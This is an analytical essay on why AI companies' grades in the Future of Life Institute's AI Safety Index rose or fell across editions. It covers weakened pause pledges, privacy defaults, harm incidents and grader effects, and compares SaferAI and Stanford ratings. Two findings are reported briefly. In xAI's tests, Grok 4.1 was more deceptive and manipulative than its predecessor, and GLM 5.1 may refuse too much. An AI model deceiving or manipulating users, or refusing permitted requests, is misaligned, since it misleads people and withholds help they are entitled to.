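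The change in Anthropic's use of customer data appears to match its change in score much better. In the first edition, the Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic and Zhipu AI kept users' conversations out of training by default, apart from those flagged for safety review. In Summer 2025, it praised Anthropic for the same practice. Anthropic then changed this default before the Winter 2025 cut-off, and its Current Harms score fell from 2.80 to 2.43. User privacy was an indicator in both 2025 editions.

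But the average score in that domain fell almost as much. Excluding OpenAI and DeepSeek, whose scores changed unusually sharply, the other four companies (Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Zhipu AI) lost about 0.42 points on average, compared with Anthropic's 0.37. Anthropic's score therefore fell about as much as the scores of companies for which FLI's main findings reported no such change in privacy.

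The new default could still explain the whole decline. Privacy was one of seven indicators, so if they were weighted equally, a drop from an A to a D on privacy would have lowered the domain score by 0.43. The new benchmarks could also explain the whole decline, and the published scores don't show how much each contributed. Someone who looked only at Anthropic would have concluded that the privacy change had lowered its score.

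Anthropic's Current Harms grade returned to B- in Summer 2026. Reviewers credited its benchmark results and its limits on domestic surveillance. FLI listed no privacy improvements among the company's progress.

### Grades for frameworks that did not change

FLI's grading sheets give the date of each company's safety framework, which makes it possible to estimate how much a Safety Frameworks score can change when a company publishes nothing new. Reviewers graded OpenAI's framework of April 15, 2025 in three editions of the index and xAI's version of August 20, 2025 in two. Zhipu AI and DeepSeek have never published a framework.

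| Company | Framework | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Same version in all three editions | 2.00 (C) | 2.55 (C+) | 2.30 to 2.69 (C+) |
| xAI | Draft in Summer 2025, then the same version twice | 1.50 (D+) | 1.50 (D+) | 1.00 to 1.29 (D) |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | None | 0.00 (F) | 0.70 to 0.99 (D-) | 0.70 to 0.99 (D-) |
| DeepSeek | None | 0.00 (F) | 0.55 (F) | 0.00 to 0.69 (F) |

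OpenAI's score rose by 0.55 points in Winter 2025 and xAI's fell by at least 0.21 in Summer 2026, although neither company had a new framework. Zhipu AI's score rose by at least 0.70 points because the index credited it with a framework that did not exist.

Some of these changes may still reflect conduct. Between the two 2025 editions, OpenAI applied its framework to GPT-5, concluded that one version of the model had reached its "High" threshold, and published an account of the process. Reviewers could reasonably have given it credit for that. In Summer 2026, reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a little credit for having dedicated safety teams.

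Still, the three companies that published new versions of their frameworks between the 2025 editions, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, gained at most 0.38 points on average. OpenAI, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek issued nothing and gained at least 0.60. So a change of about half a point in this domain, though more than one grade step, is weak evidence that a company has improved or weakened its framework. Meta and xAI gained about twice that much with their first frameworks.

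### When the companies weakened their pledges

The Future of Life Institute reported the four weakened pledges in Summer 2026. Google DeepMind's was the only Safety Frameworks grade to fall between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, from C+ to C.

However, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had weakened their pledges before the Winter 2025 edition. The table shows each company's grade in the last edition before reviewers could take the change into account and in the first edition when they could. Google DeepMind weakened its pledge in stages, so the table uses the version that dropped the pledge entirely.

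| Company | Change to the pledge | Date of the new version | Grade before | Grade after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | April 15, 2025 | D- (December 2024) | C (Summer 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | No longer commits to putting development or deployment on hold | Before November 8, 2025 | D+ (Summer 2025) | C+ (Winter 2025) |
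| Anthropic | Replaced a unilateral pause with a delay that depends on its lead over rivals | February 24, 2026 | C+ (Winter 2025) | B- (Summer 2026) |
| Meta | Replaced "Stop" at its highest threshold with "Develop with Mitigations" | April 7, 2026 | D+ (Winter 2025) | C- (Summer 2026) |

All four grades rose. Most of the old and new wording of the pledges is in the Summer 2026 grading sheet for Existential Safety, but no company's letter grade fell in that domain either.

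The four retreats differed in size. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI still says it will halt development of a model that reaches its "Critical" threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. To relax its requirements in response to a rival, it would have to acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and ensure that the overall risk of severe harm did not increase.

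Google DeepMind went further, first weakening its commitment and then dropping it. In the first version of its framework, it said it "would" put deployment or development on hold if it lacked adequate safeguards. In version 2.0, it said its response "may involve" a hold, and versions 3.0 and 3.1 contain no such commitment. Reviewers graded version 3.0 in Winter 2025. The risk areas added in that version probably helped raise the company's score despite the missing commitment.

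Google DeepMind's grade fell in Summer 2026, one edition too late for the missing pledge to pass the test. Reviewers may have noticed the change late, because FLI described it under "Update" in that edition's sheet. They also complained that nobody had clear authority to make decisions and that the framework did not provide for an audit. The fall could be as small as 0.01 points, so it may not need much explanation.

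Meta removed both of the firm rules in its earlier framework. It had promised not to release a "High" model, but can now deploy one with mitigations. In the new framework, Meta also added loss of control as a risk area and explained in much more detail how it identifies threats.

### What Anthropic gave up, and its reasons

Anthropic's change drew the most criticism. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, the company promised to pause whenever its ability to build more powerful models outstripped its ability to follow the required safety procedures, regardless of what other companies did. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post on the research blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund call version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet.

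Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The company now promises to delay development as needed only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". It can also justify going ahead with a model partly by comparing its risks with those of its rivals. If that comparison plays a major role in a decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve it.

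Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons in its announcement. First, it had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

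Second, governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and US politics had shifted toward competitiveness and growth. Third, a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards required at the highest safety levels. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organization RAND described security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined those levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but said this would have undermined the policy's intent.

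The third reason is a weak argument for dropping the pledge, because Anthropic had promised to pause precisely when it could not provide the required safeguards, and a company can stop training a model without outside help. Its argument about competition matters more. Anthropic contends that catastrophic risk depends on what several developers do, so holding itself to strict requirements while others carry on could be counterproductive. If Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, a pause could leave less careful companies with the most advanced models. But every leading company can say the same about the others, and FLI's reviewers warned that this encourages a collective race to the bottom.

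How much Anthropic gave up also depends on how firm the old promise was. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that the company could always revise the policy. Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A reader replied on the discussion forum LessWrong, objecting that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

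If the employee is right, Anthropic lost less in 2026 than its critics think, but outsiders had been relying on a promise that was never very strong. If the reader is right, Anthropic broke an important commitment, and its framework's higher grade afterward is hard to justify.

### Whether fuller frameworks made up for weaker pledges

The grades may have risen because Anthropic and Meta added enough to their frameworks to outweigh what they removed. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and promises a detailed report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also plans to have a third party check about once a year whether it has followed its procedures. A second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which are not among the risk categories in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

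Reviewers judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed among the nine companies and praised its definitions, thresholds, risk tiers and outside reviews. They considered Meta's threat modeling strong but its treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate.

The grading scale in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 report also favors fuller documents:

- A: A comprehensive framework with clear thresholds, safeguards and governance, and strong accountability.
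- B: A robust framework that covers the key risks, with defined thresholds and oversight and only minor gaps.
- C: A basic framework that lacks clear thresholds or details of governance.
- D: A weak framework that is vague about risks, safeguards and responsibility.
- F: No credible framework.

None of these descriptions mentions pausing. The December 2024 scale focused on whether a framework would protect society, and a separate indicator still covered pauses. Anthropic's framework got a D+ in that edition, when its pledge to pause was in force. The newer scale mostly describes what a framework should contain, which makes it easier to understand why Anthropic's framework got a B- without the pledge.

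Anthropic and Meta published much fuller frameworks before the Summer 2026 cut-off, and their grades rose. OpenAI and xAI published nothing new. OpenAI's grade stayed the same, and xAI's fell. Google DeepMind made a smaller revision to its framework, and its grade also fell.

But the changes are too small to settle the question. Anthropic gained between 0.05 and 0.34 points, and Meta gained less than half a point. Scores for unchanged frameworks have moved by more than that. Alibaba Cloud's grade also rose from F to D-, although the company had no framework.

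A simpler possibility is that most reviewers gave the pledges little weight to begin with, so the new material had little to offset. In its discussion of the domain, FLI attributes the sharpest criticism of Anthropic to one reviewer, who said that the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". That reviewer may have lowered Anthropic's grade while the others raised it. The four rises are consistent with either explanation, and neither supports reading a higher Safety Frameworks grade as a sign that a company has made firmer promises.

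Some of the new material also deserves less credit than it may seem to. The goals in Anthropic's roadmap are not binding. Its policy requires outside review of a risk report only in certain circumstances, and the company said in February 2026 that its current models did not yet require such a review. The chief executive still makes the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. These provisions help outsiders see what Anthropic is doing but don't require it to stop.

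Laws also account for some of the additions. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to publish frameworks describing their thresholds, safeguards and internal governance. Anthropic's compliance framework defines a large-scale harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which closely follows California's definition. Complying with a law is a real change in conduct and can properly raise a grade, but it is not evidence that the index persuaded the company to change.

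Reviewers graded version 3.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from April 29, 2026. Version 3.4 (Anthropic, 2026) took effect on July 8, after the evidence cut-off. Any comparison of the B- with Anthropic's grade in the fifth edition should account for what changed between the two versions.

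## Three disputed grade changes traced to their causes

Some of the largest grade changes in the index each have several plausible causes. OpenAI probably lost points on Current Harms in Winter 2025 partly for harm that had occurred before it received its best grade. Changes in the reviewers' judgment seem to have affected the scores of two Chinese companies, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek, more than anything the companies did. The company survey could account for up to about two thirds of Meta's rise and of xAI's fall in 2026.

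### OpenAI's Current Harms grade

OpenAI's grade in this domain rose from D+ (1.68) in December 2024 to B (3.00) in Summer 2025, when its score was the highest of any company. It then fell to C- (1.77) in the next edition and rose to C in the one after. Anthropic scored well above OpenAI in the other three editions.

The fall of 1.23 points in Winter 2025 has four plausible causes:

- Reviewers may have counted incidents that linked ChatGPT to psychosis and suicide.
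- FLI had dropped two tests of how well models resist attacks, an area in which reviewers had praised OpenAI's progress.
- Different people may have graded the domain.
- The B may have been too generous in the first place.

Part of OpenAI's fall matched a general decline in scores. Excluding DeepSeek, whose score rose, the other five companies lost 0.40 points on average, possibly because of new tests or stricter graders. Subtracting that average leaves a fall of about 0.8 points specific to OpenAI.

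The ChatGPT incidents, which Cumming blamed for much of the drop across the index, can't be the main reason the other companies' scores fell. The average score fell by 0.35 points with OpenAI included and by 0.20 without it.

The change of tests probably can't explain OpenAI's fall by itself. Suppose all indicators had equal weight and OpenAI had received an A on both tests that FLI dropped. Its other six indicators would then have averaged 2.67. If OpenAI had received an F on the benchmarks that replaced those tests, its domain score would have dropped to 2.29, still half a point above its actual score. To account for the rest of the fall, GPT-5 would have had to do worse than o3 on the indicators that stayed, or reviewers would have had to weight the new benchmarks heavily.

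The number of graders matters, and probably only two people gave OpenAI its B for Current Harms in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), compared with at least four graders in the first edition and probably three in Winter 2025. All seven Current Harms scores in the Summer report are multiples of 0.05. An average of two letter grades is always a multiple of 0.05, while an average of four would be one only about half the time.

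At least one of the two original graders must have lowered their grade or stopped grading the domain for OpenAI's score to fall as far as it did. If both had repeated their grades, even an F from the new third grader would have left OpenAI at 2.00.

#### Whether reviewers counted the incidents

None of the seven Current Harms indicators in the Winter 2025 edition covered incidents. Four were benchmarks, and the other three were protection against harmful fine-tuning, watermarking and user privacy. The closest indicator was in the Information Sharing domain, where reviewers considered whether companies report serious incidents to governments. OpenAI scored 3.00 in that domain in both 2025 editions.

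But reviewers could still have counted incidents, since the Future of Life Institute described Current Harms as covering "demonstrated safety outcomes". The institute also advised OpenAI to do more to prevent psychosis and suicide, so reviewers were clearly thinking about the subject. It gave Google DeepMind similar advice about psychological harm and suggested it consider distancing itself from the chatbot company Character.AI. Google DeepMind's score fell by only 0.40, the average for the five companies. Reviewers may have thought Google was less directly responsible, or incidents may have affected scores less than Cumming suggested.

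The Summer 2026 grades show that evidence other than benchmarks can matter a lot. The table gives each company's average results from the Future of Life Institute's grading sheet for that edition. Higher scores are better, except on the CAIS benchmarks.

| Company | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | CAIS (lower is better) | Current Harms grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 | B- |
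| OpenAI | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 | C |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 | C- |
| DeepSeek | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 | D- |
| Meta | – | – | – | – | D- |
| xAI | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 | F |
| Mistral | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 | F |

Google DeepMind's domain score is at least 1.30 points higher than xAI's, even though the two companies have the same results on three of the four benchmarks and xAI did better on the fourth. (Google DeepMind's AIR-Bench average is probably a misprint, because all four of its category scores are above 0.80, but correcting it would make little difference.) Google also has a strong watermarking system and xAI has none, but one indicator out of nine is unlikely to account for most of the gap. Reviewers criticized xAI over reports that people had used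 Grok to produce child sexual abuse material and fake nude images. If incidents could lower xAI's score by around a point in 2026, they could have lowered OpenAI's by 0.8 in 2025.

OpenAI's Summer 2026 grade also suggests that reviewers had already counted the incidents in Winter 2025. By summer, FLI had added an indicator for them, and reviewers raised the case of Adam Raine, a teenager whose family is suing OpenAI over his suicide. Yet OpenAI's score rose by 0.23 to 0.53 points, which would be odd if reviewers were holding such cases against the company for the first time. More likely, they had already done so, and GPT-5.5's good benchmark results then raised the grade.

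#### When the harm happened

Raine died in April 2025. FLI stopped collecting evidence for the Summer 2025 edition on June 24, and the Guardian article about the lawsuit that it later cited is from August 29. OpenAI therefore received its B after the harm had occurred but before it was widely known.

The events in this case happened in the first half of 2025, but the public learned about them in the second half. If FLI had known about them in June, OpenAI's Summer 2025 score would presumably have been lower and its later fall smaller. The grades therefore make it look as though ChatGPT became much more harmful in the second half of the year.

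One criticism does belong to the later period, because it concerns how OpenAI responded after people accused it of causing harm. FLI told the company to act less adversarially toward alleged victims.

Incidents best explain much of the 0.8-point drop specific to OpenAI, but an overly generous B beforehand would produce the same drop. OpenAI's score in Winter 2025 was only 0.09 above its score a year earlier, so the two graders in between may have rated it unusually highly. We can't tell from the published figures which explanation is right.

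### The rise and fall of Zhipu AI and DeepSeek

Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) scored 1.11, 0.62, 1.12 and 0.88 in the four editions, and DeepSeek scored 0.37, 1.02 and 0.47 in the last three. Changes in survey participation can't explain either pattern, because Zhipu AI answered every survey and DeepSeek answered none.

Zhipu AI's grade first fell in Summer 2025, by 0.49 points, in large part because FLI had rebuilt the index. About 0.20 points of the fall came from Information Sharing, where FLI kept only one of the old indicators. Another 0.06 came from Safety Frameworks, where the company still had nothing published. The other four domains account for the remaining 0.23 or so.

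In that edition, the Future of Life Institute acknowledged a Western bias. The first edition presumably had it too, so the bias explains a low score better than a drop in the score.

The table shows how the companies' domain scores changed afterward, with ranges for Summer 2026.

| Domain | Z.ai, Summer to Winter 2025 | Z.ai, Winter 2025 to Summer 2026 | DeepSeek, Summer to Winter 2025 | DeepSeek, Winter 2025 to Summer 2026 |
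|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | +1.15 | −1.50 to −0.80 | +1.00 | −1.00 to −0.30 |
| Current Harms | 0.00 | +0.70 to +1.00 | +0.82 | −0.97 to −0.67 |
| Safety Frameworks | +0.88 | −0.18 to +0.12 | +0.55 | −0.55 to +0.15 |
| Existential Safety | +0.33 | −0.33 to +0.37 | 0.00 | 0.00 to +0.70 |
| Governance & Accountability | −0.27 | −1.08 to −0.38 | −0.21 | −1.14 to −0.44 |
| Information Sharing | +0.92 | −0.92 to −0.62 | +1.74 | −1.04 to −0.74 |
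| Overall score | +0.50 | −0.24 | +0.65 | −0.55 |

#### Credit for obeying Chinese law

In Winter 2025, FLI gave reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules relevant to each domain. It reported that reviewers commended several practices that Chinese law requires, including labeling AI-generated content and reporting incidents.

This credit best fits the gains in Information Sharing, where reviewers said mandatory incident reporting gave Chinese companies a stronger baseline of transparency. Z.ai gained 0.92 points in the domain and DeepSeek gained 1.74, while the other five companies lost 0.19 on average. FLI had also added new indicators to the domain, so the law may not explain all of the gains.

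A company can gain points this way without changing what it does. China's interim rules for generative AI services date from 2023, before the first edition of the index. But the national standard for labeling AI content took effect in September 2025, between the two evidence cut-offs, so complying with it could count as a change in conduct.

But Chinese law is a poor explanation for the gains in other domains. The labeling standard applied to both companies, yet DeepSeek's Current Harms score rose by 0.82 and Z.ai's did not change. In Risk Assessment, FLI told reviewers that no binding national rules explicitly addressed the risks of frontier AI, and that a local rule in Shenzhen did not apply to either company's models. The Summer 2025 grading sheet had mentioned that Chinese AI services must pass a government security assessment, and reviewers had still given both companies an F.

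Z.ai's and DeepSeek's gains in Risk Assessment were mostly part of a general rise. Z.ai gained 1.15 points and DeepSeek gained 1.00, while the other five companies gained 0.74 on average.

#### The reviewer from Beijing

Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, joined the panel in Winter 2025, just as both companies' scores rose. Nothing in the published record shows that he graded them leniently.

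Zeng is also unlikely to have caused the rise on his own. DeepSeek scored 1.00 in Risk Assessment, a domain that must have had at least four graders, because no combination of three letter grades averages to Anthropic's 3.18. Even with only four graders, if the other three had given DeepSeek an F, Zeng would have had to give an A to a company that had published no tests for dangerous abilities. It is much more likely that several reviewers graded DeepSeek above an F.

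Zeng was still on the panel in Summer 2026, when both companies' scores fell, so his arrival can't explain the whole pattern unless he, his colleagues or the evidence had also changed by then.

#### What the companies did

Z.ai did more than DeepSeek to earn a better grade in Winter 2025. It had outside evaluators test its models before using the models widely inside the company, let the evaluators publish their findings without censorship, and said it was developing a plan for managing existential risk. Its chief executive also signed FLI's Superintelligence Statement. FLI credited DeepSeek with contributing to safety standards and its employees with speaking more openly about frontier risks. These steps could justify some of DeepSeek's gain in Information Sharing, but they are little evidence of how it tests its models.

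Z.ai's outside safety testing then got worse, by its own account. It told FLI in the 2026 survey that it had not commissioned any before releasing GLM-5. This is a good reason for a lower grade in Risk Assessment, where Z.ai fell from a D+ to an F. However, most companies' grades in that domain also fell.

Z.ai also improved in one domain, Current Harms, where its score rose by at least 0.70 in Summer 2026. In Winter 2025, FLI had told the company to do better on benchmarks for system and operational risks, a category that includes cyberattacks. In Summer 2026, its GLM 5.1 model scored 0.94 in that category of AIR-Bench, the best result of the eight models tested. But the model may be refusing too much, because it had the lowest score, 0.46, on a test of whether models can avoid harm while remaining helpful.

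#### The falls in Summer 2026

FLI kept its summaries of Chinese law in the Summer 2026 grading sheets, so missing evidence does not explain the later falls in grades. Reviewers may have started to give that evidence less credit. FLI now said that the ratings of all three Chinese companies largely reflected their regulatory environment "rather than independent safety leadership", and it described deferring entirely to the government as "complete passivity" in the face of existential risk. Its comments on the same kind of compliance had been much warmer six months earlier.

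The changes in the Governance grades are hard to explain by the companies' conduct. Neither company had published a whistleblowing policy by the time of either edition, but both went from a D to an F.

Lower grades in Governance and Information Sharing together reduced Z.ai's overall score by 0.17 to 0.33 points, and FLI's findings don't describe any new failing that would account for this. DeepSeek's 0.55-point fall is even less well explained. Current Harms, where reviewers criticized its benchmark results, accounts for 0.11 to 0.16 points, and no documented change in conduct explains the other 0.4 or so.

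The grade changes are more believable if Winter 2025 is left out. Between the two summer editions, Z.ai gained 0.26 points and DeepSeek gained 0.10. These modest gains fit the companies' recorded conduct better than the near tripling and collapse of DeepSeek's score.

### Meta's rise and xAI's fall in Summer 2026

Meta's score rose from 1.10 to 1.32 in Summer 2026, just after it started answering the survey, while xAI's fell from 1.17 to 0.65, just after it stopped. These changes in participation may have affected both scores, but the domain grades limit how large the effect could have been.

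| Domain | xAI, Winter 2025 | xAI, Summer 2026 | Contribution | Meta, Winter 2025 | Meta, Summer 2026 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 1.18 (D) | D- | −0.080 to −0.030 | 1.18 (D) | D+ | +0.020 to +0.087 |
| Current Harms | 0.57 (F) | F | −0.095 to +0.022 | 1.33 (D+) | D- | −0.105 to −0.055 |
| Safety Frameworks | 1.50 (D+) | D | −0.083 to −0.033 | 1.62 (D+) | C- | +0.013 to +0.063 |
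| Existential Safety | 0.40 (F) | F | −0.067 to +0.050 | 0.33 (F) | F | −0.055 to +0.062 |
| Governance & Accountability | 1.20 (D) | F | −0.200 to −0.083 | 1.28 (D) | D+ | +0.003 to +0.070 |
| Information Sharing | 2.20 (C) | D | −0.200 to −0.150 | 0.85 (D-) | D+ | +0.075 to +0.142 |

#### How much the survey could explain

If all the Information Sharing indicators have equal weight, answering the survey directly adds at most 0.43 points to a company's score in that domain. Meta's score there rose by at least 0.45, so the survey could account for nearly all of its gain. xAI's score fell by at least 0.90, so more than half of its loss must have another cause.

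In the overall scores, xAI went from 0.07 points ahead of Meta to 0.67 points behind, a swing of 0.74. The direct credit accounts for at most 0.14 of that swing.

The survey could also have affected grades in Governance & Accountability. xAI has no public whistleblowing policy, but it described in its Winter 2025 answers who oversaw its whistleblowing process, how independent its investigations were and how it protected employees from retaliation. Without new answers from xAI, reviewers may have had little to grade. Meta shared details of its policy for the first time, which may have given reviewers more to grade.

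But Z.ai and DeepSeek also went from a D to an F in this domain, though Z.ai answered both surveys and DeepSeek answered neither. Something else was lowering the grades of companies without public policies, and it may have lowered xAI's as well.

If we generously attribute the direct credit and the whole change in Governance to the survey, it accounts for 0.08 to 0.14 of Meta's 0.22-point gain and 0.16 to 0.27 of xAI's 0.52-point loss. Missing answers about outside testing could also have hurt xAI in Risk Assessment. Counting all of its loss there raises the upper limit to 0.35, leaving at least 0.17 points unexplained. The survey's real effect on xAI was probably smaller, given what happened to Z.ai and DeepSeek.

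#### What else lowered xAI's score

xAI's Safety Frameworks grade may have fallen because the company did not seem to be using its framework. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI's safety report on Grok 4.1 did not assign the model a risk level under the framework. A reviewer could reasonably lower the grade of a policy that a company has published but doesn't visibly apply.

In Information Sharing, reviewers gave xAI less credit for the views of its chief executive, Elon Musk. In Winter 2025, FLI noted that Musk spoke openly and regularly about extreme risks. In Summer 2026, reviewers described the company as "largely silent on most policy questions" apart from Musk's personal support for SB 1047, a bill from 2024. It is fair to distinguish Musk from his company, but reviewers could have done so just as fairly in the earlier editions.

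There is also evidence that xAI's models got worse in some ways. In xAI's own tests, Grok 4.1 was more deceptive and manipulative than its predecessor. The most serious criticism concerned the sexual images that people had made with Grok, including images of minors. But xAI already had an F in Current Harms, so even a drop from 0.57 to zero in that category would have lowered its overall score by less than 0.1 points.

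xAI's grade fell sharply, but most of the fall was in domains other than the one that covers its most harmful conduct. Better benchmark results may also have partly offset the new incidents. In Winter 2025, FLI singled out xAI for an exceptionally poor AIR-Bench result, but in Summer 2026 Grok 4.3 scored close to DeepSeek.

#### What Meta did

Meta's improvement in Risk Assessment is the clearest case of better conduct in this edition. In Summer 2025, FLI found that Meta gave almost no details of its tests on Llama 4 Maverick for chemical, biological and cyber risks, and published no numerical results. For its newer model, Muse Spark, Meta published a long report that covers these risks and loss of control of AI.

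Meta also reported unfavorable results, including that Muse Spark met the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological threats before safeguards were added. Outside organizations, including Apollo Research and SecureBio, took part in the safety work, and Meta said outside testing finished before it used the model widely inside the company.

Meta's Risk Assessment score rose by at least 0.12 points, while six of the other seven companies graded in both editions got a lower letter grade. The report was public, so Meta would probably have deserved a better grade even if it had ignored the survey. Its fuller safety framework added another 0.01 to 0.06 points to its overall score, even though the pledge to pause was weaker.

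Meta's grade in Current Harms probably fell for two reasons. FLI had no results for Muse Spark on any of the four benchmarks, so reviewers lacked evidence for four of the nine indicators. Reviewers also criticized Meta's record on child safety, citing a $375 million jury finding and incidents involving sexual companion chatbots. FLI doesn't say how reviewers treated the missing results. If they counted the missing results against Meta, part of the drop reflects a lack of testing rather than a more harmful model.

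Meta had also followed some of FLI's earlier advice. In Winter 2025, FLI urged it to be more cautious about releasing model weights, the files that let anyone run and modify a model, and Meta kept Muse Spark's weights private. That should have helped it on the indicator for protecting safeguards from fine-tuning, but its Current Harms score still fell by at least 0.33 points.

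## Other ratings as a check, and how editions could be made comparable

Two other groups have rated AI companies more than once, and in 2025 both lowered their scores for companies whose grades FLI had just raised. The disagreement is weak evidence about conduct, because both groups had changed their own methods between ratings. FLI could separate the causes of its own grade changes with a few additions to its grading, without naming the reviewer behind any grade.

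### SaferAI's ratings of risk management

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024. It assessed how six companies looked for flaws in their models, analyzed threats and reduced risks (Chow, 2024, *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*). Anthropic came first with 2.2 out of 5, and xAI came last with 0. SaferAI released its second ratings on July 17, 2025, the same day as FLI's Summer 2025 edition. This time it scored companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria.

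| Company | SaferAI, October 2024 | SaferAI, 2025 | FLI overall, December 2024 to Summer 2025 | FLI Safety Frameworks, same editions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 44% | 34% | 2.13 to 2.64 | D+ to C |
| Google DeepMind | About 28% | 20% | 1.55 to 1.76 | D- to D+ |
| Meta | 14% | 21% | 0.65 to 1.06 | F to D+ |
| xAI | 0% | 16% | 0.75 to 1.23 | F to D+ |

The 2025 percentages come from SaferAI's full paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The July figures, reported in MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025), were one percentage point higher for Anthropic (35%) and Meta (22%). Google DeepMind's 2024 figure is an estimate from Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), which put it at twice Meta's.

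SaferAI and FLI both raised their ratings of Meta and xAI, but SaferAI lowered Anthropic and Google DeepMind while FLI raised them. SaferAI considered all of a company's public documents in 2024 and only its framework in 2025, which makes the two falls easier to reconcile with FLI's grades. Semafor wrongly reported that SaferAI had run "the same analysis" both times.

Stelling and colleagues made this change because a framework is a lasting commitment, while a research paper may describe something the company did once. For example, Anthropic described an open-ended search for unknown dangers in 2022, but if its framework doesn't mention this, it is unclear whether the company still does it. Companies that publish a lot outside their frameworks could lose the most from this change, which could explain both falls. Google DeepMind objected that the report left out some of its safety work.

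SaferAI also added companies' internal governance, which it had not scored in 2024 and which now makes up a quarter of the score. In *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a post about the first ratings, it explained that it had left governance out for fear of counting the same strengths twice, but wanted to cover it next time. Governance is Anthropic's best area, at 49%. Without it, the company's 2025 average would be about 29%, so the addition made its fall look smaller. Google DeepMind and Meta would tie at about 23% without governance, so Meta's one-point lead in the paper comes from that addition.

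Anthropic's conduct may also have contributed. The company revised its Responsible Scaling Policy shortly after SaferAI's first ratings, while FLI was still collecting evidence for its first edition. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI criticized the new version for replacing precise thresholds with vaguer descriptions. If FLI's reviewers took the revision into account, their first grade was based on a different version of the policy than SaferAI's first rating, so the two changes in score don't cover the same period of conduct.

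#### A better comparison, from later in 2025

SaferAI now aims to keep its method fixed and to rescore companies that revise their frameworks. Google DeepMind issued a new version of its framework between SaferAI's July ratings and the scores in the paper, and FLI's reviewers graded that same version in Winter 2025. In FLI's Safety Frameworks domain, Google DeepMind went from the same letter grade as Meta to at least 0.68 points ahead. SaferAI rated it below Meta in July and still slightly below in the paper.

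The two groups appear to have valued different things in the same document. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind covered more of their suggested risk areas than any other company, but they took off points for wording that left the company free to decide later. FLI's reviewers gave the company a much higher grade than before, even though the new version of its framework had dropped a commitment to pause development. The higher grade in that domain is therefore better evidence that the framework became broader than that its commitments became firmer.

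xAI is a similar case. FLI gave its draft and its formal framework the same score, 1.50. SaferAI lowered some of its scores because the formal version no longer promised outside testing of safeguards, and it noted that xAI had removed specific capability thresholds from the draft. (FLI's report that the formal version has numerical thresholds can still be right if these are different ones.)

SaferAI's scores also seem steadier. Anthropic scored 35% in July and 34% in the paper, apparently for the same version of its policy, whereas FLI's scores for unchanged frameworks have moved by half a point or more on a 4.3-point scale. SaferAI has a checklist for each criterion and publishes the quotation and reasoning behind each of its 780 scores, which leaves graders less room to score the same text differently. But it checks only whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment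 is.

### Stanford's transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of how much they disclose about their main model. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Stanford University (2025) announced that transparency had declined since 2024.

The paper behind the announcement is more careful. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, wrote that the fall could come from different indicators, companies, reporting methods or models, as well as from companies disclosing less. Their published scores allow a rough division of the 17 points:

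- About 3 points came from the departure of five companies that together had averaged about 63 points.
- About 5 or 6 points came from lower scores at the nine companies in both editions.
- About 8.5 points came from adding Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney, which averaged only 21.5.

So only about a third of the fall occurred at the nine companies that the team had scored before. Seven of them lost points, but IBM gained 31 and Writer gained 16.

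Part of that third reflects a harder test rather than a loss of transparency. The team kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, adapted 36 from old ones and wrote 55 new ones. Companies could previously earn a point for describing their model's abilities as vaguely as "text generation", but now they have to list the abilities they trained it for. A company that disclosed the same things in both years could therefore lose points.

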